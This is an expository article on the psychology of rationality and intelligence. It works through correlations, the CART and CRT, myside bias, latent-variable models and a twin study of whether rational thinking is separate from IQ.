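Whether a total score is the right measure depends on what rationality is. If the tasks all measure one general ability, each with its own irrelevant quirks, adding them up cancels those out, and 0.62 is closer to the true correlation. But Stanovich and West expect rationality to have more separate components than intelligence. If they are right, some of what cancels out in the sum is real skill specific to one kind of problem.

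Each task in the example correlates 0.30 with intelligence, so if two tasks had nothing else in common, they would correlate 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 with each other. They actually correlate 0.15, so intelligence accounts for more than half of what they share. Adding up task scores strengthens whatever the tasks share, which here is mostly intelligence. We should therefore expect the total to correlate highly with IQ even if each task also measures a separate rational skill.

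The table applies the normal model to all four correlations. They measure different things, so the largest isn't necessarily the best estimate. Correcting the composite's 0.62 using the reliabilities of single tasks would also be wrong, because adding up the tasks has already removed much of their noise.

| Correlation | Example | Shared variance | Expected rationality at an IQ of 130, in standard deviations | Chance of below-average rationality at an IQ of 130 | Chance that someone above the median on one measure is above it on the other |
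|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Single task, uncorrected | 9% | +0.60 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.43 | Corrected for restricted range | 18% | +0.86 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.54 | Corrected for unreliability | 29% | +1.08 | 10% | 68% |
| 0.62 | Ten tasks added together | 38% | +1.24 | 6% | 71% |

People with an IQ of 130 who reason worse than average are fairly common in the first row and unusual in the last. Even in the last row, 29 percent of people above the median in intelligence are below the median in rationality.

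### Is intelligence necessary for rationality?

Vervaeke can't infer from the 0.3 correlation that intelligence is necessary for rationality. Under the normal model, 26 percent of people with an IQ of 70 are above average in rationality, the same as the percentage of people with an IQ of 130 who are below average. A correlation is also the same in both directions, so if it could show that intelligence is necessary for rationality, it would show equally well that rationality is necessary for intelligence.

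Real data might not fit the normal model, and then intelligence could be necessary for high rationality. But we couldn't tell from the correlation. Suppose that intelligence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each person's rationality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and their own intelligence. Intelligence is then strictly necessary for high rationality, and the correlation is 0.65. A normal distribution can also have a correlation of 0.65, even though intelligence sets no ceiling on rationality there.

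Telling the two apart requires a scatterplot. With intelligence on the horizontal axis and rationality on the vertical axis, the ceiling produces a triangle. Hardly anyone is in the upper left corner, with low intelligence and high rationality, and rationality varies more as intelligence increases.

Psychologists have looked for this triangle in research on creativity, where J. P. Guilford proposed that a high IQ is almost necessary for creativity but not sufficient. In *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) examined two samples of about 450 people each, in which intelligence and creativity correlated 0.19 and 0.27. They mainly tested whether the correlation disappears above a certain IQ, and found no sign that it does. They also checked whether the scatter around the line changed with the predicted level of creativity.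 It did not, which also counts against a triangle.

Others measure the empty corner directly with necessary condition analysis, which draws a ceiling line over the data and calculates how much of the plot lies empty above it. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) applied it to eight studies totaling 12,255 people and concluded that intelligence is necessary for creativity.

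But a corner can be empty for other reasons. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables and still found large empty corners when high scores on the outcome and low scores on the predictor were both rare. Dul and colleagues (2019) replied in *Necessary Condition Analysis*, recommending that researchers shuffle the scores many times to see how often chance alone leaves a corner that empty. They acknowledged that passing this test rules out chance but doesn't prove necessity.

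That is a serious limitation, because an ordinary correlation also leaves few people in the corner. In *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, Feraco (2026) simulated data with a correlation of about 0.40 and no ceiling. The method still produced an average "necessity effect" of 0.20 with 250 people and 0.17 with 10,000. The effect was smaller in the larger sample because it included more of the rare people who fall in the corner. In other simulations, increasing the number of response categories from four to seven roughly doubled the effect while barely changing the correlation.

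Reasoning tasks seem especially likely to produce false positives. When the average score on a card task is 0.74 out of 10, almost nobody scores high at any level of intelligence, so the upper left corner will be nearly empty whether or not intelligence is necessary. Student samples also include few people of low intelligence. A convincing test would need many people across the whole range of intelligence, and reasoning tasks that a fair number of them can solve. The corner would also have to be emptier than an ordinary correlation of the same size would make it, and stay that way as the sample grew.

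The weaker claim that tasks like these require some minimum of intelligence is surely true, because someone who can't follow the bat-and-ball problem can't reason their way to 5 cents. This follows from what the tasks require, so it would be just as true if the correlation were 0.1 or 0.8. It also leaves open how low the minimum is.

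## Which rational skills go with intelligence, and which do not?

Intelligence goes fairly closely with some rational skills, such as reasoning about probabilities, and hardly at all with others. The CART shows this range well because the same people took all 20 subtests. In *The Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich, West and Toplak group the subtests by what makes them hard. Two, on probabilistic and scientific reasoning, require both knowledge and careful thought. Ten test whether people avoid the easy answer, and four mainly test knowledge. The last four are questionnaires about beliefs that interfere with good reasoning, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories.

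The CART also has four scales for thinking dispositions: actively open-minded thinking, deliberative thinking, future orientation and differentiation of emotions. People rate themselves on these, and the ratings don't count towards the total score.

The full test takes up to three hours, and 747 people took it. According to the blog Scattered Thoughts' notes on the book, 350 were paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The table combines two interviews in which Stanovich gave many of the correlations with cognitive ability, Hale's *Rationality Quotient* (2016) and Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*.

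| Subtest | What a high scorer does | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Uses base rates and sample sizes, avoids the conjunction fallacy | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Scientific reasoning | Tests hypotheses properly, controls variables | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Belief bias in syllogisms | Judges whether a conclusion follows, believable or not | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Probabilistic numeracy | Does arithmetic with probabilities | 0.45 to 0.55 |
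| Reflection versus intuition | Solves problems like the bat and ball | about 0.50 or higher |
| Financial literacy | Knows basic facts about money and economics | about 0.50 or higher |
| Knowledge calibration | Is no more confident than accurate | 0.38 |
| Argument evaluation | Rates arguments apart from personal opinion | 0.38 |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Rejects conspiracy theories | 0.34 |
| Anchoring | Makes estimates that ignore an irrelevant number | 0.25 to 0.35 |
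| Framing | Chooses the same way when only the wording changes | 0.28 |
| Expected value | Picks the better gamble | 0.21 |
| Preference anomalies | Keeps preferences consistent across descriptions | fairly low |
| Temporal discounting | Waits for a larger sum of money | 0.06 |

Stanovich told Hale that overconfidence and argument evaluation each correlate 0.38 with intelligence, but in the other interview he put both correlations between 0.25 and 0.35.

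Noise in the subtests doesn't explain the spread in their correlations with intelligence. *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2016) reports a median reliability of 0.73 for the 20 subtests, with four below 0.60. Correcting the framing correlation for a reliability of 0.73 would raise it from 0.28 to 0.33. Even if the temporal discounting subtest had a reliability of only 0.50, its correlation would rise from 0.06 to 0.08.

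Some subtests may also mix several skills. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, gave a Dutch translation of the shorter version to 185 first-year engineering students and checked whether the items in each subtest measured one thing. In seven of the 12 subtests (counting the open-mindedness scale as one), no subset of the items formed a single scale. The scientific reasoning items were barely related to one another. But the students left a fifth of the answers blank on average, and the researchers counted most blanks on the reasoning subtests as wrong, so the study isn't a very reliable test of this.

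### The total score

In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) found the 0.695 correlation between total CART scores and cognitive ability startling because the book presents rationality as something IQ tests ignore. He also writes that the two share over two thirds of their variance, but squaring 0.695 gives 48 percent. The ability measure was mostly verbal, consisting of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist, and Ritchie expects that a fuller IQ test would have given a higher correlation.

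In the normal model from the previous section, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.695 cuts the chance that someone with an IQ of 130 is below average in rationality from 26 percent to about 3 percent.

But the two figures are compatible, because one is for single tasks and the other is for the total of 20 subtests. Visser reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the total score. Alpha measures how much the parts of a test rise and fall together, and with 20 equally weighted parts, an alpha of 0.86 means that they correlate about 0.23 with one another on average. The subtests then need to correlate only 0.36 with ability, on average, for the total to correlate 0.695 with it, by the formula for combined scores.

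The subtests have different weights in the total. Probabilistic reasoning is worth 18 points and scientific reasoning 20, while disjunctive reasoning (problems like the one about Jack, Anne and George) is worth 6. According to Scattered Thoughts, the two big subtests alone correlate 0.88 with the total. Both are near the top of the table, so the total favours the skills that go with intelligence. Stanovich now regrets computing a total because it suggests that rationality is one ability.

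The correlation was only 0.50 for the short form, which has 11 of the subtests. The choice of subtests probably isn't the main reason, because short and full scores correlate 0.97. The short-form study used 372 university students, who vary less in ability than the people in the full study, and it relied on their self-reported SAT scores.

### One version of the problem or both

The correlation for a given bias also depends on how researchers present the problem. In a standard framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other offers a choice between 400 deaths for certain and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. The options are the same, but more people take the gamble when they read about deaths.

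In a between-subjects design, each participant reads only one version, and the bias is the difference between the two groups' answers. Individuals don't get a bias score, because nobody knows how they would have answered the other version. To find out whether intelligence helps, researchers split the participants in half by ability and compare the size of the framing effect in the two halves. In a within-subjects design, everyone answers both versions, and anyone whose answer changes has shown the bias.

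*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies, which found that many classic biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. When each student saw only one version of a problem, students with higher cognitive ability were about as prone as others to framing effects, anchoring, the conjunction fallacy, outcome bias and base-rate neglect. They were also about as prone to the sunk-cost effect (continuing something because of what one has already spent) and omission bias (judging harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction).

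In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that ability did help people avoid four biases: belief bias in syllogisms, the tendency in the card task to pick the cards that the rule mentions, denominator neglect, and probability matching. Someone showing denominator neglect might prefer a bowl with 8 winning beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. As an example of probability matching, if a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, many people bet on heads 70 percent of the time. They win 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of their bets, but would win 70 percent if they always bet on heads.

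Whether ability helps students avoid the conjunction fallacy depends on the study's design. Ability helped when students saw the two descriptions of Linda side by side, as in the earlier studies. It made no difference when one group judged the bank teller and another judged the feminist bank teller. More able students are more likely to notice that one description includes the other, but they can only notice this if they see both.

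LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found the same pattern for need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thought. Neither need for cognition nor being asked to justify their choices reduced framing effects when participants saw only one version of a problem. When participants answered both versions, those high in need for cognition were more consistent, but their answers to the first version were no different from anyone else's. They seem to have recognised the second version and matched their answer to the first.

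Aczel and colleagues warn that showing people both versions of a problem can make the expected answer obvious, so a within-subjects test partly measures whether people spot what the experimenter is after. But a test of individuals needs both versions, so the CART spreads them out over the session. Its framing correlation of 0.28 may therefore reflect how well people notice what is being tested more than how easily wording sways them. Outside the laboratory, people see only one version of most decisions. A patient hears that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or that it has a 10 percent death rate, but seldom both.

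On the other hand, the between-subjects design is an imprecise way to look for a link with intelligence. Suppose researchers split N people into four equal groups, by which version of the question they see and by high or low ability. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between the two framing effects is 4/√N. With 200 people this is 0.28, so the margin of error is about 0.55. If the framing effect were 0.75 standard deviations in the less able half and 0.25 in the more able half, a study of that size would miss the difference about half the time. One null result is therefore weak evidence. Seven studies covering many biases are better evidence, at least against a large effect of intelligence, but they tested university students, and a modest effect in the wider population remains possible.

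### Myside bias

The most studied case is myside bias, which means judging evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes. To measure it, Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against making students pay the full cost of their university education, then counted how many more arguments each student gave for their own side. In other experiments, people rate the quality of arguments about abortion that experts consider about equally strong, or look for flaws in a made-up study that supports or contradicts their opinion.

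Stanovich and West also tested this bias between subjects. One group of American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4 percent thought that the United States should ban it. Another group read that the Ford Explorer was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51.4 percent thought that Germany should ban it. The statistic was a real one for the Explorer. Students above the median in ability showed the bias just as much as students below it. Some of the gap might come from students feeling less entitled to tell another country what to ban, rather than from bias, but this would not explain why ability made no difference.

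The other methods gave similar results. In Toplak and Stanovich's study, the number of extra arguments people gave for their own side did not correlate with their ability. Stanovich and West examined 15 policy issues on which students favoured their own side, and the bias was no smaller in the higher-ability half on any of them.

Ability does improve reasoning on these tasks, whether or not people like the conclusion. The psychologist Paul Klaczynski and colleagues found that people with more verbal ability gave better critiques of flawed studies, both welcome and unwelcome. But people were harsher on the unwelcome studies, and this extra harshness did not change with verbal ability. The same pattern may explain the CART's correlation of 0.38 for argument evaluation, which seems to contradict the zero correlations. In the 1998 version of that task, students scored well if their ratings of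 arguments followed experts' ratings after the researchers controlled for the students' own opinions. A student could therefore score well and still rate every argument for their own side a point too high.

A bias score of this kind is a difference between two scores, and differences are noisy. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate 0.60, the reliability of the difference is

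(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

Noise like this would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.21, but several of the observed correlations were almost exactly zero.

In the interview with Beautiful Minds, Stanovich suggests a different reason for the zero correlations. People who show a lot of myside bias on one issue don't necessarily show it on another, and some beliefs provoke much more of it than others. He therefore thinks psychologists should explain the bias more by studying beliefs and how they spread than by studying what kind of person holds them.

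If he is right, intelligence could have correlated only weakly with the bias. Suppose that people's bias scores on any two issues correlate only 0.10. Even a trait that correlated perfectly with the stable part of the bias would then correlate just √0.10 = 0.32 with the score on a single issue. A trait that correlated 0.30 with the stable part would correlate about 0.09 with that score. So the lack of a link with intelligence doesn't show that fair-mindedness is a separate ability that some people have and others lack, because there may be little stable difference between people for any trait to predict.

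### Can intelligence make reasoning worse?

A few studies have found that more able people do worse. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, reported clear framing effects among people with high working memory capacity and none among people with low capacity. They suggest that people with more capacity elaborate on the details of the problem, including the misleading ones. But they tested only 86 people. By the calculation above, the margin of error on such a comparison is about 0.85 standard deviations, so the result could easily be due to chance.

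The evidence is better on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several biases to 482 undergraduates and asked how likely they and other students were to commit each one. Most rated themselves as less biased than their peers, and the gap was slightly *larger* among students with higher cognitive ability. A high SAT score does give a student some reason to expect to do better than average on a reasoning task. This confidence was mostly unfounded, though, because students with larger blind spots generally showed no less bias on the actual tasks. In Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich concludes only that cognitive ability gives no protection from the blind spot, at least among university students.

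The best-known evidence that ability can make things worse is an experiment on motivated numeracy that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2017. They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy and then a table of results. For some participants, it was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, because 75 percent of the people who used it got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. It looks effective because the number 223 stands out. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime fell or rose in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban had worked and sometimes that it had backfired.

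More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics. On the handgun problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 45 points for more numerate people.

Kahan's explanation is that people use their numerical skill selectively. People who like what the table seems to show at first glance stop there, while those who dislike it look for a mistake, which the numerate ones can find. On this account, numeracy widens the gap between the political camps without making anyone less accurate. When highly numerate people got a problem wrong because they disliked the correct answer, they mostly failed to use a skill that less numerate people didn't have.

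Later studies have made it doubtful that numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning. Ballarini and Sloman failed to reproduce the finding in 2017, and Kahan and Ellen Peters responded with new data in which it appeared again. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) found no clear support for it. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. People in these studies do still tend to favour answers that suit their politics.

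The original interpretation is also open to the objection that Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs about gun bans as well as in their loyalties. Someone who has read that such bans reduce crime may distrust a table that seems to show the opposite, without any wish to defend their party. In three studies published in 2021, Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand measured people's prior beliefs and controlled for them. Political identity still affected reasoning, but its effect was no stronger among the cognitively sophisticated. Sophistication did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior beliefs.

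Whether that is irrational depends on what people are asked. It is sensible to weigh a surprising result against what one already knows, as Bayes' rule requires. But Kahan's participants only had to say what the table showed, so their prior beliefs about gun control were irrelevant. There is fairly good evidence that intelligence often fails to reduce bias, but little evidence that it increases bias, apart from the small effect on the bias blind spot.

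### Why ability helps with some tasks and not others

Stanovich and West think that cognitive ability helps when a task requires people to hold back a belief or intuition for some time and includes a cue to do so. In their syllogism problems, participants are instructed to assume that the premises are true, even if they seem false. One problem states that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and asks whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, and participants who have read the instructions know that their opinion of cigarettes is irrelevant, but they still have to keep it from affecting their answer. According to research cited in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018), instructions to reason logically help only people with high cognitive capacity. By contrast, people who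 rate arguments about abortion are not told to set their own views aside, and abler people seem no more likely to think of doing so.

The bat-and-ball problem doesn't fit this account well. It comes with no warning, yet performance on problems like it correlates about 0.50 with intelligence. Perhaps the problem itself acts as a warning, since anyone given a sum in a psychology experiment may suspect a trick. Scattered Thoughts argues that someone with the relevant education can easily tell what most CART questions are testing. Such a person can apply Bayes' rule when a question plainly calls for it but may never think of it in daily life. If so, the CART's correlations with intelligence are higher than they would be for the same skills in ordinary use.

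Knowledge matters too. Most of the subtests at the top of the table draw on things people have to learn, such as probability, experimental method and finance, and intelligent people tend to learn these more easily. Students in later years also scored higher on the CART, which fits this explanation, although weaker students may have dropped out by then.

The subtests that correlate least with intelligence mostly concern preferences. The expected value questions involve easy arithmetic and small stakes, so the answers may depend less on ability than on how much a person likes to gamble. Someone who takes a smaller sum today over a larger one next month may need the money today. Framing and preference anomalies are real inconsistencies, but no single answer is wrong. To catch the mistake, a person would have to remember an earlier question and realise that the current one repeats it in different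 words.

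## Is rationality a separate ability?

If rationality is a separate ability, people who avoid one kind of error should tend to avoid other kinds too, and general intelligence shouldn't fully explain that tendency. Ordinary correlations test this poorly, because noise weakens correlations between single tasks, while combining tasks strengthens whatever they share. Psychologists try to avoid these problems with latent-variable analysis, which estimates what several tests have in common and uses that estimate instead of the raw scores.

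### How latent-variable analysis works

A researcher gives the same people several rationality tests and several intelligence tests. The model splits each score, in standard deviations from the average, into two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The factor is whatever the tests of one kind share. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the proportion of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The rest of the variance comes from random noise and any skill that only that test requires.

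Nobody can observe the factor, so the loadings have to come from the correlations between tests. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, two tests of the same factor correlate only because of that factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Three tests give three such products, which is enough to work out all three loadings. For the first test,

λ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃),

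where λ₁ is its loading, r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on.

When one test measures rationality and the other intelligence, their correlation also depends on the latent correlation φ between the two factors:

r = λ(rationality test) × φ × λ(intelligence test).

Noise lowers the loadings but does not change φ. The usual correction for unreliability has a similar purpose but removes only noise, while latent-variable analysis also removes any skill specific to one test. This is a drawback if some of those skills are part of rationality.

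To check whether the two factors are one, researchers fit the model twice, once with φ estimated from the data and once with φ fixed at 1. Each version implies a correlation for every pair of tests, and a chi-square statistic measures how far these are from the observed correlations. If fixing φ at 1 makes the fit clearly worse, the factors differ. If it doesn't, there is no statistical reason to separate them, though a small sample may be unable to distinguish 0.9 from 1. Even a latent correlation of exactly 1 would show only that the two vary together, and separate things can do that, as the almost perfect correlation between the lengths of people's left and right legs shows.

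### Ten ability tests and four rationality tests

Burgoyne and colleagues did this kind of analysis on their 331 participants, aged 18 to 35. Three of the ten ability tests measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. Three measured working memory capacity, for example by having people remember letters while solving equations. The other four measured attention control, the ability to stick to a goal when something triggers an automatic reaction. In one, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and the participant has to look at the other side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second.

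Participants also took four rationality tests. The first three consisted of ten card problems, seven conjunction problems like the one about Linda, and a set of problems that pit a base rate against a stereotype (such as the one with 996 women and 4 men). The fourth resembled the disease problem, and people who did better on the other tests tended to give answers *further* from the correct one, as Stanovich and West had also found in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues think confusing wording may explain this, since some of the problems didn't give the false positive rate, and they left the test out of the analysis. That seems reasonable, but they acknowledge that the result could also be evidence against a general rationality ability. If researchers keep only the tests that correlate with each other, rationality will look more like a single ability than it is.

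The three remaining tests correlated 0.49 (conjunction and base rates), 0.29 (conjunction and cards) and 0.19 (base rates and cards). By the formula above, the conjunction test has a loading of √(0.49 × 0.29 / 0.19) = 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.57 for base rates and 0.34 for cards. These loadings almost exactly match the published ones in the first column of the table.

| Test | Loading on the rationality factor | Loading on the general factor | Loading on the rationality-specific factor |
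|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction problems | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Base rates against stereotypes | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Card problems | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The latent correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54. Fixing it at 1 made the model fit significantly worse, raising the chi-square statistic by 39.68, when a rise of 3.84 would have been significant at the 5 percent level. Raven's matrices and the conjunction test show why. The matrices have a loading of about 0.77 on fluid intelligence, by the same formula. If fluid intelligence and rationality were one factor, the two tests should correlate at about 0.66, the product of their loadings (0.86 × 0.77), but they correlate at only 0.39.

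The method does not always separate two abilities. In this study, it separated the tests of rationality from intelligence, but it did not separate attention control from fluid intelligence. Those two had a latent correlation of 0.93, and fixing it at 1 raised chi-square by only 1.66, which could easily be chance.

The last two columns of the table come from a second model, in which general intelligence affects all 13 tests and an extra factor affects only the three rationality tests. General intelligence alone would make the conjunction and base-rate tests correlate 0.45 × 0.31 = 0.14. The extra factor adds 0.73 × 0.48 = 0.35, for a total of 0.49, which matches the observed correlation. Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that rationality tests share something that intelligence tests don't measure.

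However, the second model adds little evidence, because it mostly restates the latent correlation of 0.54. Multiplying each loading in the first column by 0.54 gives the second column to within about 0.02, and multiplying by √(1 − 0.54²) = 0.84 similarly gives the third.

Calling the factor "rationality" is also questionable. The factor accounts for 74 percent of the variance on the conjunction test but only 11 percent on the card problems. Both the conjunction test and the base-rate test give people a short description and ask which of two options is more likely, and the description often suggests the wrong one. People who have learned not to trust such descriptions would do well on both. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the factor mainly reflects probabilistic reasoning and that similar question formats may have inflated the loadings. The good fit of a single factor to the three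 tests is weak evidence, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly.

### What attention control explains

In the same study, rationality had a latent correlation of 0.56 with fluid intelligence, 0.44 with working memory capacity and 0.49 with attention control. These three abilities overlap heavily, so the researchers asked how much of the first two links would remain among people with equal attention control. The formula for this is

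r(xy without z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Working memory correlated 0.79 with attention control, and its link with rationality dropped from 0.44 to 0.10, not significantly different from zero, after accounting for attention control. Fluid intelligence correlated 0.85 with attention control, and its link with rationality dropped from 0.56 to about 0.32. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that attention control helps people hold back the first answer that comes to mind, and that fluid intelligence adds something else, perhaps the ability to think of new hypotheses.

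This explanation is plausible, but the statistics behind it are fragile. The researchers could not at first distinguish attention control from fluid intelligence, so to compare them they had to drop the attention test, out of four, that was most closely related to fluid intelligence. Dropping a different test might have changed the result. In any case, attention control is too close to what intelligence tests measure to explain what rationality requires beyond intelligence.

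### The search for a general rationality factor

Studies with a wider range of tasks have mostly not found one strong factor. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, factor analyses of rationality tests often yield more than one factor. They cite Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff (2005), Elise Weaver and Thomas Stewart (2012), and Predrag Teovanović and colleagues (2015), who presented their results as evidence against a one-factor theory of rationality. Nikola Erceg and colleagues (2022) found some evidence for a weak factor, but numeracy and actively open-minded thinking mostly explained it.

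Simon Jackson and colleagues (2016) got a similar result with different predictors. Three things fully accounted for the correlations between their reasoning tests: fluid intelligence, how readily people become confident as evidence builds up, and how much evidence they require before deciding. Good reasoners tended to be more intelligent, slower to become confident and more demanding about evidence. The last two traits may make up the rationality-specific factor found by Burgoyne and colleagues, who controlled for ability but didn't measure confidence or thinking dispositions. If so, the factor would be real but would reflect how people approach problems more than an additional ability.

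Others argue that tests of rationality measure nothing beyond intelligence. Nikki Blacksmith and colleagues (2019) studied decision-making competence, which is measured with tasks on framing, sunk costs, overconfidence and the like. They concluded that it is distinct from general mental ability in theory but redundant with it in practice. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007), who found the 0.61 correlation between such tasks and Raven's matrices, also found a correlation of 0.50 with reading comprehension. Neither suggests complete redundancy. Correcting for measurement error would raise the 0.61 to 1 only if the reliabilities of the two tests multiplied to 0.37, for example if both were 0.61, and Raven's matrices are usually more reliable than that. But a fuller set of intelligence tests could well raise the correlation, so near-redundancy is harder to rule out.

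### The dispute over the Cognitive Reflection Test

Many studies skip the battery of tasks and use the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) alone. Its questions, such as the bat-and-ball problem, seem to measure directly whether people check an intuitive answer, and the test takes only a few minutes. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) found that the CRT predicted performance on a range of heuristics-and-biases tasks even after they controlled for cognitive ability. The CRT would therefore be a very efficient test of rationality, if it measures something other than intelligence or skill at maths.

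The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) overlaps heavily with intelligence. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) report a correlation of 0.62 between intelligence and a seven-item version of the test. That version had a reliability of 0.70, so correcting for measurement error in the CRT, but not in the intelligence measure, raises the correlation to 0.62 / √0.70 = 0.74. Welsh, in *What is the CRT?*, describes a growing consensus that the test shares most of its variance with numerical and other cognitive abilities.

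The test has other weaknesses. Primi, Morsanyi and colleagues note that it is so hard that many people outside highly educated groups score close to zero. The original problems are also well known, and Glöckner and Jekel point out that people who have seen them before do better. The correlation between time and accuracy is only about 0.18, which is weaker than we would expect if correct answers came from stopping to think.

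Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel argued in 2020 that the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is simply a maths test. They then ran a study with Frederick, who devised the CRT, and Kahneman to settle the matter. In that study, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), 4,407 people were given eight CRT problems and eight maths problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. In one of the CRT problems, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. The hammer costs $15, but 67 percent answered $30.

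Scores on the CRT and the maths test correlated 0.75, and the latent correlation was 0.88, but two factors still fitted the data clearly better than one. The CRT explained 20 percent less variance than the maths test in basic numeracy. It explained 38 percent more in a set of trick questions that needed little or no maths, 30 percent more in preferences about risk and delay, and 16 percent more in beliefs about evolution, religion, the paranormal and profound-sounding nonsense.

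Meyer and colleagues also told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. People who are told that an answer is wrong don't have to notice the error themselves, so the second score should depend more on maths and less on reflection. As expected, it predicted numeracy better than the first score did, and it was much worse at predicting performance on the non-mathematical trick questions and the preferences. The two scores were about equally good at predicting the beliefs.

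This is good evidence that the CRT isn't only a maths test, but weaker evidence that it measures rationality. The researchers scored preferences by counting how often people chose the options that high CRT scorers had chosen in earlier studies, so it isn't surprising that the CRT predicted them. Rejecting religion isn't a normative answer in the way that 5 cents is. The strongest result is for the trick questions, which closely resemble the CRT. Since the comparison was with maths ability, part of the CRT's advantage could still come from other aspects of intelligence, such as verbal reasoning.

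Glöckner and Jekel studied decisions with no misleading first impression to resist. Their 249 participants each made 250 choices based on several uncertain clues and 16 choices between gambles. People with higher CRT scores chose more rationally in both tasks. The same model of rapid, coherence-seeking thought best described both high and low scorers' choices, but high scorers seemed to apply the process more consistently. One would expect this if the CRT partly measures a general efficiency of thought, as intelligence tests do.

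### Bates's twin study

The most direct challenge to the idea that rationality is a separate ability comes from a 2025 study by the psychologist Timothy Bates in the journal *Intelligence*. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes the method. Bates used data on 1,570 people from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. The intelligence tests covered vocabulary, numerical reasoning and finding patterns in letters and numbers, and the only rationality test was the CRT.

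RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* summarises three models that Bates compared. In the first, rationality and intelligence are separate. In the second, they overlap, but the CRT also captures a separate problem-solving ability. In the third, the CRT is another test of general intelligence, like the vocabulary test and the others. The third model fitted best, and adding a separate rationality factor did not improve it. Bates told Dolan that the CRT is "a great little IQ test", and according to the online discussion *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, it had a loading of 0.70 on the general factor.

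Researchers can estimate the influence of genes by comparing twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins have more similar CRT scores, genes are probably part of the reason. Researchers can also correlate one twin's CRT score with the other twin's intelligence. If that correlation is higher among identical twins, some of the same genetic differences affect both CRT scores and intelligence. Bates found that CRT scores were strongly heritable and that much of their overlap with intelligence was genetic.

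But genetic overlap doesn't show that two traits are the same. The twin study *Heritability of preferred thinking styles and a genetic link to working memory* looked at people's preference for rational thinking, which is a disposition, not a test score. It put the genetic contribution to this preference at 34 percent and found that shared genetic effects accounted for 60 percent of the preference's relationship with working memory capacity. Yet liking to think things through is clearly different from being able to hold many items in memory. Bates did not measure this kind of disposition.

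The loading of 0.70 alone doesn't establish RiotIQ's conclusion that the CRT had little room to measure anything but intelligence. It means that general intelligence accounts for 49 percent of the variance in CRT scores, and the rest is a mixture of noise and anything else the test measures. If the reliability was 0.70, as for the seven-item version above, intelligence accounts for 0.49 / 0.70 = 70 percent of the variance that isn't noise, which leaves 30 percent for something else. If the reliability was 0.50, almost nothing is left. A short test may well be that noisy, so RiotIQ's conclusion could be right.

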